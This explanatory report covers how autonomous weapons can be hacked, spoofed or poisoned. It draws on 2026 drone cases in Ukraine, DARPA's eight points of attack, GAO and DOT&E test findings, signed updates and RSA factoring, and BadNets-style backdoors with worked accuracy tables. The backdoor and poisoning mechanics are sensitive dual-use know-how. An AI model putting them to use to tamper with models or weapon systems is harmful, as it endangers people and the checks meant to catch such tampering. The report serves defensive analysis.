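# How Autonomous Weapons Can Be Hacked, Deceived or Disabled, and What That Adds to Uncertainty in War

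## Autonomous weapons, their software and the ways to stop them working

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. People still build it, launch it and tell it roughly where to go, but software decides which object to hit and when. That software usually includes learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

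An enemy can therefore stop an autonomous weapon without shooting it down. Breaking into its code, corrupting its training data or showing its camera something misleading may leave the machine intact but useless. These are forms of denial of capability, which means making a weapon, or a whole class of weapons, unable to do its task when its owner needs it, with or without physical damage. Before a battle, an army that relies on autonomous weapons cannot be sure whether someone has already disabled them, nor can its enemy be sure that the attack will work.

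Most drones in the war in Ukraine fall outside the definition. A pilot flies the common attack drone remotely, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and other models fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes a type in between, in which a remote pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the "last mile". One attraction is that jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, no longer protects the target once the drone has locked on. Such drones were increasingly common at the front by January, according to *NYT* (2026), Charter 97's summary of earlier Times reporting. News reports often call them autonomous, although a person chooses the target.

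The line between a target chosen by software and one chosen by a person is not always clear. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn. The smaller the area a person marks out, the less the software has left to choose, and if the area contains only one vehicle, the person has in effect chosen the target.

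### Autonomous weapons in use in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and that once close it selected its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. Inside drones from this and other attacks on the city, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module in the July drone was unencrypted, so investigators could read the code and see what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. The drones had no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

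The missing antennas are weak evidence of autonomy on their own, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs none either. The case for autonomy rests on the recognition code, and knowledge of the code comes from officials on one side of the war. Nvidia confirmed that the Times's photographs showed its product, but those photographs were of two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. The fatal drone also did not reach the tanks, so its choice of them as a target is an inference. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relays the Times's reporting, as Meduza does, so all three accounts rest on one investigation. It is still a good investigation, and its explanation fits the hardware.

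Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The wording is careful because an older claim involves soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report by Matthew Sparkes, in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that a test near Bakhmut two years earlier had killed two Russian soldiers. The testers sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The test was a one-off, and a drone manufacturer's word is weak evidence for it.

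The Russian and Ukrainian armies were still experimenting with autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026. Ukrainian officials say the Russian tests over Zaporizhzhia began in May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea. According to Meduza, the two sides had used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after a person had picked the target.

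The United States has tried a more cautious arrangement. On 15 October 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, sent four driverless vehicles across a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in a test that US European Command had requested. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes one vehicle climbing a hill, guided by satellite imagery, and stopping halfway up when it spotted a possible target. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target roughly 300 yards away. The vehicles moved and detected targets themselves, but a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, which draws on a DARPA blog post. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), also cites Jason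 Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, as saying that the robots do not fire until a person gives the order.

Since a person kept that decision, the Fort Knox vehicles were not autonomous weapons. An attack on their software would still matter, because the operator decides based on what the vehicles detect. The operator can refuse a wrong target, but has no chance to approve a strike on a tank that the software failed to detect.

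### From camera to strike

The Zaporizhzhia drone illustrates how such a weapon gets from sensor to strike. Its camera supplied a stream of images. Many weapons use satellite navigation to find their position, but this one used stored pictures of the terrain to track visual landmarks and stay on course. Near the gas station, a recognition component searched the camera's images for the kinds of object it had learned to identify.

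In a typical design, that component returns a label ("propane tank"), the object's position in the image and a score for how well the object fits the label. A decision rule then determines whether the drone attacks. It might require the score to stay above a set value for several images in a row while the drone is inside a permitted area. Flight control converts the target's position in the image into movements of motors and control surfaces many times a second. A piloted drone also has a radio link that sends video to the pilot and commands to the drone. The Molniya had no radio link, so an enemy could not attack it through one and nobody could call it back.

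Programmers normally write the decision rule, flight control and radio software by hand, while target recognition comes from training. Landmark tracking may be hand-written or trained. The two kinds of software can run on separate hardware. United24 Media reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined a downed Geran-2, a larger Russian attack drone, and found a new processing unit built around an Nvidia Jetson alongside the old flight controller and navigation system. The analysts believe the new unit handles target recognition and steering in the last stage of flight.

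The Fort Knox vehicles also mix the two. They came out of a programme called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). In January, DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) described the programme as nearing its end after years of trials with the Army and Marine Corps. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* reports that the programme produced a reusable package of algorithms, datasets and neural network models that can drive several types of vehicle off-road without GPS or a route mapped in advance.

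A patient reader can trace a mistake in hand-written code to a particular line. This isn't possible with a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs fit the examples. No single number stands for "tank". Avin and Amadae (2019) write in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that developers can specify, scrutinise and test the learning algorithm, but cannot scrutinise the behaviour it produces to the same degree as a set of rules. If every tank in the training images was white, the network may have learned to recognise whiteness instead of tanks, and it will still pass any test that uses white tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality. It first encountered anything the simulation left out when it flew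 over a real city.

The hand-written part is still vulnerable. Large programs contain mistakes, and Avin and Amadae note that a patient and resourceful adversary can often find one and build an exploit, a method that uses the flaw to make the software do what its owner did not intend. A flaw that the maker does not know about, and so has not fixed, is called a zero-day. One standard defence is to shrink the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider can interact with the system, for instance by cutting it off from every network. Autonomy makes this harder, because complex behaviour in an unfamiliar place needs many inputs. A drone that finds its targets by sight can operate without an antenna but still needs a camera, and anyone on the ground can put things in the camera's view.

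### DARPA's eight points of attack

An attacker can target the data and training used to develop a drone's AI, as well as the drone itself. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective contractors for a DARPA programme, includes a diagram of this whole attack path. The programme is to build a red team for battlefield AI, a group of testers who attack their own side's system as an enemy would.

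In the diagram, data poisoning means altering training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. An adversarial input is something an attacker places in front of a sensor, or inserts into its data, to make a learned component make a mistake. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted version. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

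| Point | What the attacker does | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arranges the scene while developers are recording training data | Data poisoning |
| 2 | Interferes with the sensors themselves | Jamming, spoofing or deception, depending on the sensor |
| 3 | Corrupts data on its way from the sensors into the data store | Intrusion into software or networks, as a route to poisoning |
| 4 | Enters the database and changes what it holds | Data poisoning by way of an intrusion |
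| 5 | Changes the model itself | Tampering with models, for example at a supplier |
| 6 | Degrades the live data that reaches the running model | Jamming or intrusion |
| 7 | Probes the model to learn about it or to recreate its training data | Preparation for deceiving target recognition |
| 8 | Shows the running model a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch | Deceiving target recognition; a trigger also needs earlier tampering |

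These attacks differ more in timing than in technique. An attacker at points 1, 3, 4 or 5 can act while the weapon is still in development, perhaps years before anyone fires it, but the change must survive every later round of training and testing. Patches and sensor interference don't require such early planning, but someone has to get them to the right place when the weapon arrives. Point 8 includes both patches, which exploit errors the model already has, and triggers, which work only if an accomplice has already planted the matching backdoor, for instance at point 4 or 5.

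The diagram deliberately leaves out many attacks. Bastian's programme covers attacks that make the AI err, including those that do so through hacking or radio interference. It excludes traditional attacks whose effect is purely electronic or digital, such as crashing the flight controller or cutting a radio link. Autonomous weapons are vulnerable to these too, and an attacker who can crash the flight controller does not need to fool the recogniser.

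An attack could target any of the eight points, but that doesn't mean one has succeeded there. Bastian wrote in slides from March 2025 that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and that most academic work had ignored both physically feasible attacks and the system around the model. The surrounding system matters because an error has to pass through the rest of it before it changes what the weapon does. If a patch fools the recogniser in one image, but the decision rule requires ten such errors in a row to call off the attack, the drone still attacks.

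### What an attack achieves, and what the attacker has to know

Degrading a weapon is the mildest effect, because the weapon still works, but more slowly or less accurately. In one of DARPA's planned exercises, the attackers try to lower a vehicle's average speed. Denying leaves the weapon unable to do its task at all. The attacker may not have to break anything to do this, since many weapons have a fallback mode, a preset response to losing the communications link, the position fix or confidence in the data. If a drone is programmed to return home whenever its position is uncertain, an attacker can keep it from its task for as long as they can keep its position uncertain.

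A misdirected weapon works normally but strikes the wrong thing, perhaps a decoy or a bystander. Turning a weapon on its owner is the extreme case and is much harder, because the attacker has to choose where the weapon goes, not just spoil its aim. Bastian's slides mention both hijacking human control of a drone and redirecting its autonomous behavior with manipulated data. Owners will notice some of these effects more easily than others. It is easy to notice that drones never took off, but a drone without a radio can't report that it hit a decoy, so its owner may count the mission as a success.

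How much of this an attacker can do depends on what they know. With full access, meaning the source code or the trained model, they can search at leisure for inputs that cause errors and test each one before using it. With query access, they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see how the system works inside. Avin and Amadae describe how security researchers automate this for ordinary software by trying huge numbers of input combinations until one causes a failure. They rank access to the compiled program, the form that a machine runs, between full and query access, because reverse engineering can recover much of what the source code would have shown. An attacker with no access has to guess at weaknesses from how the weapon behaves in public and from the errors similar systems make.

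The defenders' level of access can change during a war. Some of the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and came down largely whole. A drone with no radio link has to carry its trained model, terrain pictures and target list on board. Encryption would make the model harder to extract, but the computer is not an obstacle, since Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups. Each dud that lands intact can move the defenders from no access towards full access, and a force that launches cheap autonomous drones in waves should expect some to land intact.

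## Breaking into the weapon's software and control network

Defenders can learn how a type of drone works by taking apart a dud, but to affect the other drones, an intruder has to get code or false data into them. This usually starts with a foothold, which is a computer or account near the weapon, such as a technician's laptop, where the intruder can already run commands.

### From a foothold to the weapon

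*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes how an attack usually proceeds. Attackers first learn what they can about the system and look for a flaw. This may be a zero-day or an old flaw that the vendor has fixed but the weapon's owner has not yet patched. Vendors announce their fixes publicly, so attackers know where to look on machines still running the old version. Attackers then get in wherever it is easiest, work their way towards the machines they want, and may wait for a good moment before doing damage.

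Suppose a technician plugs a laptop into each of an army's attack drones before every mission to load maps and check the flight controller. An intruder first has to get malicious code onto the laptop, perhaps with an infected memory stick or a stolen password. The technician's account may lack permission to change the loading software, so the intruder probably also needs a second flaw or an administrator's password. Attackers often combine flaws that aren't serious alone. The drone then has to accept the file the laptop sends. This may be the hardest step if the drone checks who made the file, but if it installs any file in the right format, the intruder only has to learn the format.

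The effect the intruder wants determines what else they need. Crashing a computer takes little understanding. In some tests GAO reviewed, simply scanning a weapon system made parts of it shut down. Sending a drone to the wrong place takes knowledge of its navigation software. To make a drone ignore one type of vehicle, the intruder has to understand the recognition model and the decision rule, test the change somewhere, and ensure the drone still passes its pre-launch checks. Doing all this requires close to the full access that a captured drone can provide.

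Other footholds make different demands.

| Foothold | What the intruder needs | What it puts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance laptop | Physical access, an infected storage device or a technician's password | Each weapon the technician plugs in |
| Ground station | A way into its network, or an operator's account | The weapons it controls, and what the operator sees on the screen |
| Update server | A flaw or password at the supplier or depot that runs it | Every weapon that installs from it, if the weapons accept an altered file |
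| Data link | A transmitter within range, plus the encryption keys or a flaw in the receiver's software | Weapons that are listening at the time |

In 2015, according to GAO, researchers remotely broke into an internet-connected component of a civilian vehicle, a Jeep Cherokee. From there they reached the internal network that links the car's control units, which let them shut off the engine and control the brakes. The internet-connected component had no need to command the brakes, but it shared a network with units that did.

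### Weapons with no internet connection

Several programme officials told GAO that weapons were more secure than other systems and typically had no direct connection to the internet. Such an air gap keeps out casual attackers, but people still have to bring in maps, software and mission data, using memory sticks, discs and laptops that may have been connected to other networks.

Indirect connections are easier to overlook. A weapon may connect to an electrical system that connects to the public internet. GAO compares this with the 2013 breach at Target, the American retailer, where attackers got in through a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor. Target's payment system had no direct internet connection, but the attackers reached it through less important machines on the same network.

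Attackers can also break in through radio and radar receivers. A receiver's software has to process a signal before it can tell whether the signal is genuine, and a flaw in that processing can let a hostile transmission crash the software or take it over, which jamming can't do. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions in exercises in fiscal year 2023. A year earlier, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* described radio-frequency threats as a new and serious challenge and reported a shortage of red teams able to imitate a state.

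A drone without an antenna can't be hacked by radio. But the Zaporizhzhia drone's terrain pictures and recognition model were loaded before launch, and whoever controlled the loading computer could have changed them. An attack on such a drone has to be made before launch, and it has to work unsupervised because the intruder can't send a command to trigger it in flight.

An attacker's physical presence matters more for such weapons. Pentagon testers distinguish remote users from insiders and "near-siders". Insiders have an account and access to the equipment. Near-siders have no account but can get close to the equipment, as a visitor touring a warship can. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote users but did not keep out insiders or near-siders.

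### What American testers found

GAO's review drew on reports of cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major weapons under development that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have kept them from carrying out their missions. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time, and a third made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

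The testers rarely needed great skill. Several systems used commercial or open-source software with the default password still in place, so the testers looked it up online. One team guessed an administrator's weak password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such timings mean little, because whether a password takes hours or days to guess makes no difference to an enemy with months to work.

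Operators often failed to notice test intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. One intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. When testers rebooted a different system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

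Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers found. In one programme, only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been corrected, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said that they had a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. Even a well-run programme can be slow to install fixes. Officials on one said they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days of release, but fully testing a fix could take months. Some deployed weapons receive new software only when they return to particular locations.

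Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They pointed to lists of security controls they had installed. Others dismissed their test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this access makes up for the time and money that testers lack. The testers' argument is stronger, because one team had only 41 hours with its system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years on it and can learn much of the same information from captured equipment. The objection does apply to the two testers who got into a system in an hour and took full control in a day, since GAO doesn't say what they knew when they started.

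The 2018 findings have limits. The weapons were still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the flaws before anyone fielded them. GAO withheld their names, so we can't tell whether any could select its own targets. It also looked only at very large programmes, each expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy. A cheap drone like the Molniya may have more flaws because its makers are less careful, or fewer because it has less software.

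More recent figures measure how much testing is done, not how many flaws exist. GAO's 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* found that fewer major programmes were completing cybersecurity assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Of 19 programmes on a fast-track route meant to produce something within five years, four had done or planned the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before. Several programmes intend to test later, but flaws discovered late are harder to fix.

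Most programmes also had no strategy for zero trust, the principle that a network should verify every user and device, including those already inside it. Some said this was because the weapon had no network connectivity, and officials had told GAO roughly the same thing eight years earlier.

DOT&E's verdicts look somewhat better. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to keep working under enemy attack. Four were not survivable and two were only partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed. This may be progress, but if two of the six had failed, the 2025 share would have been only a third. Survivability also covers missiles and other physical threats. As in 2018, testers were not allowed to attack some networks and subsystems.

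The same report lists, by title only, a February 2025 study of "demonstrated risks to military platforms" through civil and tactical data links. The office has apparently seen weapons or their carriers attacked through such links in tests, though the title doesn't specify which ones or how badly they were affected.

DOT&E now has fewer people to look for faults. A further GAO study, reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), found that a 2025 reorganisation cut the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Staff told GAO that they now covered weapons outside their expertise, and that forces were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO also found that 90 programmes had been removed from an oversight list of 173. However, DOT&E's annual report says the list had 173 programmes at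 the end of September 2025, after the reorganisation, so the net reduction is unclear.

### The record in and near war

The best-documented wartime intrusion hit the supply of modified software for Russian drones. Russian forces use large numbers of consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI, and a group of Russian developers supplies "1001", a modified version of the drones' firmware, the basic software that runs their hardware. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, 1001 removes the manufacturer's flight limits, resists false GPS signals better and allows larger batteries. The developers don't offer it for public download. Service centres install it from special laptops, known as terminals, which fetch updates from a central server.

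In July 2025 intruders breached the servers, put false messages on the terminals' screens and then disabled the system. The developers announced the breach, which is good evidence that it happened because they had nothing to gain by inventing it. They told operators to disconnect their terminals and called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low". According to an analysis from Tufts University, they later checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. This finding is weaker evidence than their announcement of the breach, because they had an interest in showing that their product was safe.

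The effect on the fighting is unknown. The developers said that about 200,000 drones had received the firmware by that March, and nothing suggests that those drones stopped flying. Without working terminals, service centres couldn't modify new drones or reinstall the firmware on old ones, so the attack denied Russian forces some future drones while the outage lasted. If the intruders had instead put altered firmware into the update system, the terminals might have installed it on one drone after another.

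Ukrainian military intelligence had earlier claimed a larger success against the same kind of target. According to Kyiv Post, it said its hackers had disabled servers behind Russia's modified DJI drones, including a friend-or-foe identification service, and that Russian forces had lost access to their drones. A server failure could easily stop operators from configuring equipment or streaming video through the servers, but without evidence from the Russian side, it's harder to believe that it grounded drones already in use.

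Claims about Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker, are weaker still. Hackers who said they had attacked it in July 2025 predicted that thousands of drones would not reach the front "anytime soon". The Record could not verify this, and Gaskar said its facilities had kept working despite an attempted attack. In 2022, Ukraine accused Russian hackers of preparing malware against Delta, the system that combines its drone, satellite and camera data into a picture of the battlefield. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attempt during preparation, so it is at most evidence of intent.

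Early in 2025, reports appeared of Ukrainian drones carrying malware intended for whoever captured them. Russian troops reprogram and reuse Ukrainian drones that come down after jamming. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* reports claims from those doing the reprogramming that the malware burns out USB ports and can reveal the new operator's location. Euromaidan Press, relaying a Forbes article, adds that it can hijack the reused drone. That account is based on a social media video and a Reddit post about it. All of these effects are technically plausible, particularly the damage to USB ports, but nobody has published the malware or counted the drones that carry it.

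If the reports are right, the Ukrainians have reversed the usual attack by using drones that the enemy captures to break into the enemy's workshops. Even a few infected drones might make technicians slower to plug in the next one, which would help protect the secrets inside it.

None of these cases shows an intruder taking over a weapon in flight, and the DJI drones have human pilots. The public record is also a biased sample, because a hacker group gains from announcing a success, while a state that had hidden code in its enemy's weapons would lose its advantage by revealing it.

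The US Army's problem with its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is well documented, although no known attack resulted from it. NGC2 is meant to combine data from many separate military systems in one picture. Its applications support drone operations, electronic warfare and planning. Although NGC2 isn't itself a weapon, an intruder there could interfere with the orders and target information that weapons and their operators rely on.

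On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer in this area, signed an internal memo about the prototype. The memo recommended treating it as a "very high risk", according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* quotes the reason as the "likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access". Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, so a password stolen from any one of them would have given access to everything. Among other shortcomings, dev.ua lists poor code in third-party applications and gaps in basic security practice. ExecutiveGov quotes Chiulli complaining of an apparent rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight".

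The Army did not dispute the findings. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Officials said that they had fixed the problems immediately and held an exercise on 15 September without delay. Ten days is long enough to restrict users' access but seems short for fixing code from many outside suppliers. The network has since grown. In June 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) described it as moving from prototyping to delivery, and by August it had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army leaders told Axios that they had excluded vendors that couldn't meet the security requirements.

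There is strong evidence that the prototype had serious flaws in September 2025, but no public evidence that anyone exploited them. That lack of evidence is less reassuring than usual because Chiulli's main worry was an intruder the Army could not detect.

### Signed updates and old keys

Digital signatures are the standard protection against attacks through an update server. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the weapon uses a matching public key to check the signature before it installs anything. A file altered on the server or the technician's laptop fails the check, so the protection doesn't depend on either machine being secure.

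RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on how hard it is to split a very large number into its factors. The maker picks two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. The public key consists of *n* and a second number, *e*. The private key is a number *d* such that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

To sign an update, the maker first computes its hash, a short fingerprint *h* that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Leaving aside some padding that real systems add, the signature is then

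*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The weapon computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which should give back *h*, and compares it with the hash of the file that it received. Anyone can do this check, but producing an *s* that passes takes *d*, and anyone who can factor *n* can work out *d*.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key approved the file, which may still contain a mistake or malicious code inserted during development. A thief who steals the key can sign anything. An old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the weapon must also block downgrades to earlier versions. Signed updates don't stop attacks on a program that is already running or attacks that make the server unavailable, and they would not have kept the "1001" terminals working in July 2025.

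The key also has to be long enough. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number on 19 September 2026. The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month. Weis said that 1024-bit keys, once a common choice, are now vulnerable to many organisations that own data centres full of graphics processors. Factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly thirty times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, by the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size. A state could do that much computing, though a hobbyist would struggle to.

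If a weapon relies on a 1024-bit key to check its updates, a capable enemy should now assume that it can forge those updates. The enemy would need the public key, which any captured copy of the weapon contains, and enough access to deliver the forged file. The owner can switch to a longer key but must install it in every weapon, by hand if the old key is stored in memory that software can't change. Some older weapons might still use 1024-bit keys, since weapons stay in service for decades, but a factoring record isn't evidence that any particular fielded weapon does.

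### AI and the race to find flaws

AI has made flaws in software much easier to find. By mid-November 2026 public databases had recorded more than 100,000 of them for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, much the same share as before, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. These figures leave out any zero-day that a military is saving for a war.

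Repairs have sped up where a large company controls the code. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Repairs elsewhere lag badly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found in other people's software. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a confirmed fix. The backlog is large, though VulnCheck's review was critical and some of the reports may have been recent.

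These figures are for civilian software, but they matter to weapons because many weapons contain commercial and open-source components and inherit their flaws, as GAO noted in 2018. When a maintainer publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison faster too. A weapons programme that takes months to test the fix leaves its weapons exposed to a publicly known flaw during that time. Discovering more flaws makes this worse unless programmes also test and install fixes faster.

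Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own weapons' source code for flaws before fielding them, using the same AI tools as attackers, who must first capture or steal a copy. For critical parts, defenders can also prove mathematically that certain kinds of flaw are absent. Cheap drones may also be easier to keep up to date than warships, since each drone flies once and the next batch can leave the factory with corrected software. An army with a large stockpile loses that benefit because it has to unpack the stored drones to update them.

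Faster updates would help protect weapons that stay in service. According to HigherGov, the Army's plans for fiscal year 2026 include better electronic and automated delivery of software to deployed weapons. That would reduce the months of exposure, but it would also regularly connect more weapons to an update server and make the server and its signing key much more valuable to attackers.

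## Tampering with training data, models and suppliers

Signed updates don't protect a weapon if someone tampered with its recognition model before the maker signed the file. Such tampering is hard to spot because it changes only the model's numerical weights, which a reviewer can't read like code.

### How false examples become hidden behaviour

A recogniser learns from images that people have labelled "tank", "bus" and so on. The training program runs each image through the network, measures how far the answer is from the label, and adjusts the network's numbers to shrink the error. Over many rounds it tries to make this total as small as possible:

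*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *L*(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ).

Here *x*₁ is the first image, *y*₁ is its label, *f*(*x*₁) is the network's output, and *L* measures how wrong that output is. A false label counts in this sum as much as a true one, so anyone who can change some images or labels can change what the network learns.

The crudest data poisoning changes labels at random, which makes the model worse at recognising everything. A more selective attacker relabels only one type of target, for example by marking every picture of a certain missile launcher as a truck. The model then overlooks that launcher but otherwise works normally.

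To plant a backdoor, the attacker leaves the correctly labelled pictures of the launcher in place and adds copies that show it with a small painted mark, labelled "truck". To keep its total error low, the network must learn to recognise plain launchers correctly and classify marked ones as trucks. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced this attack on neural networks, compares the result to two networks working side by side. One recognises objects, the other looks only for the trigger (here, the painted mark), and a final step lets the second overrule the first. The attacker usually can't add a second network because the customer has fixed the design, but training can teach the existing network both jobs.

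When war begins, the enemy paints the mark on its real launchers. If a drone's camera captures one, the recogniser labels it "truck" with a high score, so the decision rule does not trigger an attack. With a different false label, the same method could make the drone attack the wrong target.

Checking the labels doesn't always catch poisoned training data. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the images but every label remains correct. It treats model poisoning separately, as an attack that changes the model itself and may never touch the training data.

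### What an accuracy test can establish

Suppose an army tests a recogniser on 10,000 images that were not in the training set, and 100 of them show the launcher. An unpoisoned model gets 9,500 right. The table uses invented figures to compare it with three poisoned models.

| Model | All 10,000 images | The 100 launcher images | Launchers with the painted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 95% | 95% |
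| Poisoned to be worse at everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Poisoned against launchers | 94.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoored | 95% | 95% | 0% |

The model that is worse at everything has a visibly lower overall score. Missing every launcher hardly changes a model's overall score, because 95 extra mistakes in 10,000 lower it by less than one percentage point, but a breakdown by target type makes the fault obvious. The backdoored model passes both checks because none of the test images contains the mark. The army can't fill in the last column because it doesn't know what mark to look for.

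The sampling error on the test's 10,000 images is about 0.4 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000)), so the army can be fairly confident that the model would score between 94.6 and 95.4 per cent on more images of the same kind. Images in battle may differ, because the enemy chooses how many of its targets carry the mark, and none did in the test. If a share *q* of the targets carries the mark and the model misses all of those, its accuracy on targets is 0.95 × (1 − *q*). Marking half the targets cuts accuracy to 47.5 per cent, and marking all of them cuts it to zero.

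Stray triggers in the test set would probably not reveal the backdoor either. If 20 of the images contained the mark, the model would make about 19 more mistakes and score 94.81 per cent, a drop within the sampling error. Testing on more clean images would make the score more precise but would not show how the model responds to the mark. Testers need other methods to find a backdoor, such as searching for possible triggers or examining the network's internal activity.

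### From stop signs to language models

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their untampered network read 99.5 per cent of them correctly. They used a bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the corner of the image as the trigger, and trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error rate on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version of the attack, the network was trained to read every marked digit as the next one up, and it did so more than 99 per cent of the time.

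They then tried a harder task, closer to what a weapon must do. They used 8,612 images of American roads to train a detector that finds traffic signs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. As triggers, they digitally added stickers about the size of a Post-it note to the images. The detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy on clean images.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
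|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The detector with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the untampered detector, a drop that does not show in the averages. A customer might have noticed it by comparing the two detectors, but customers who pay someone else to train a model usually have no untampered version to compare it with.

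Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how reliably.

Their attacker was also unusually powerful, because it controlled the whole training process. In the digits experiment, they reported that the backdoor worked even when marked images made up only 10 per cent of the training data. At that rate, someone looking through a real dataset would probably notice the same sticker on one in ten vehicles.

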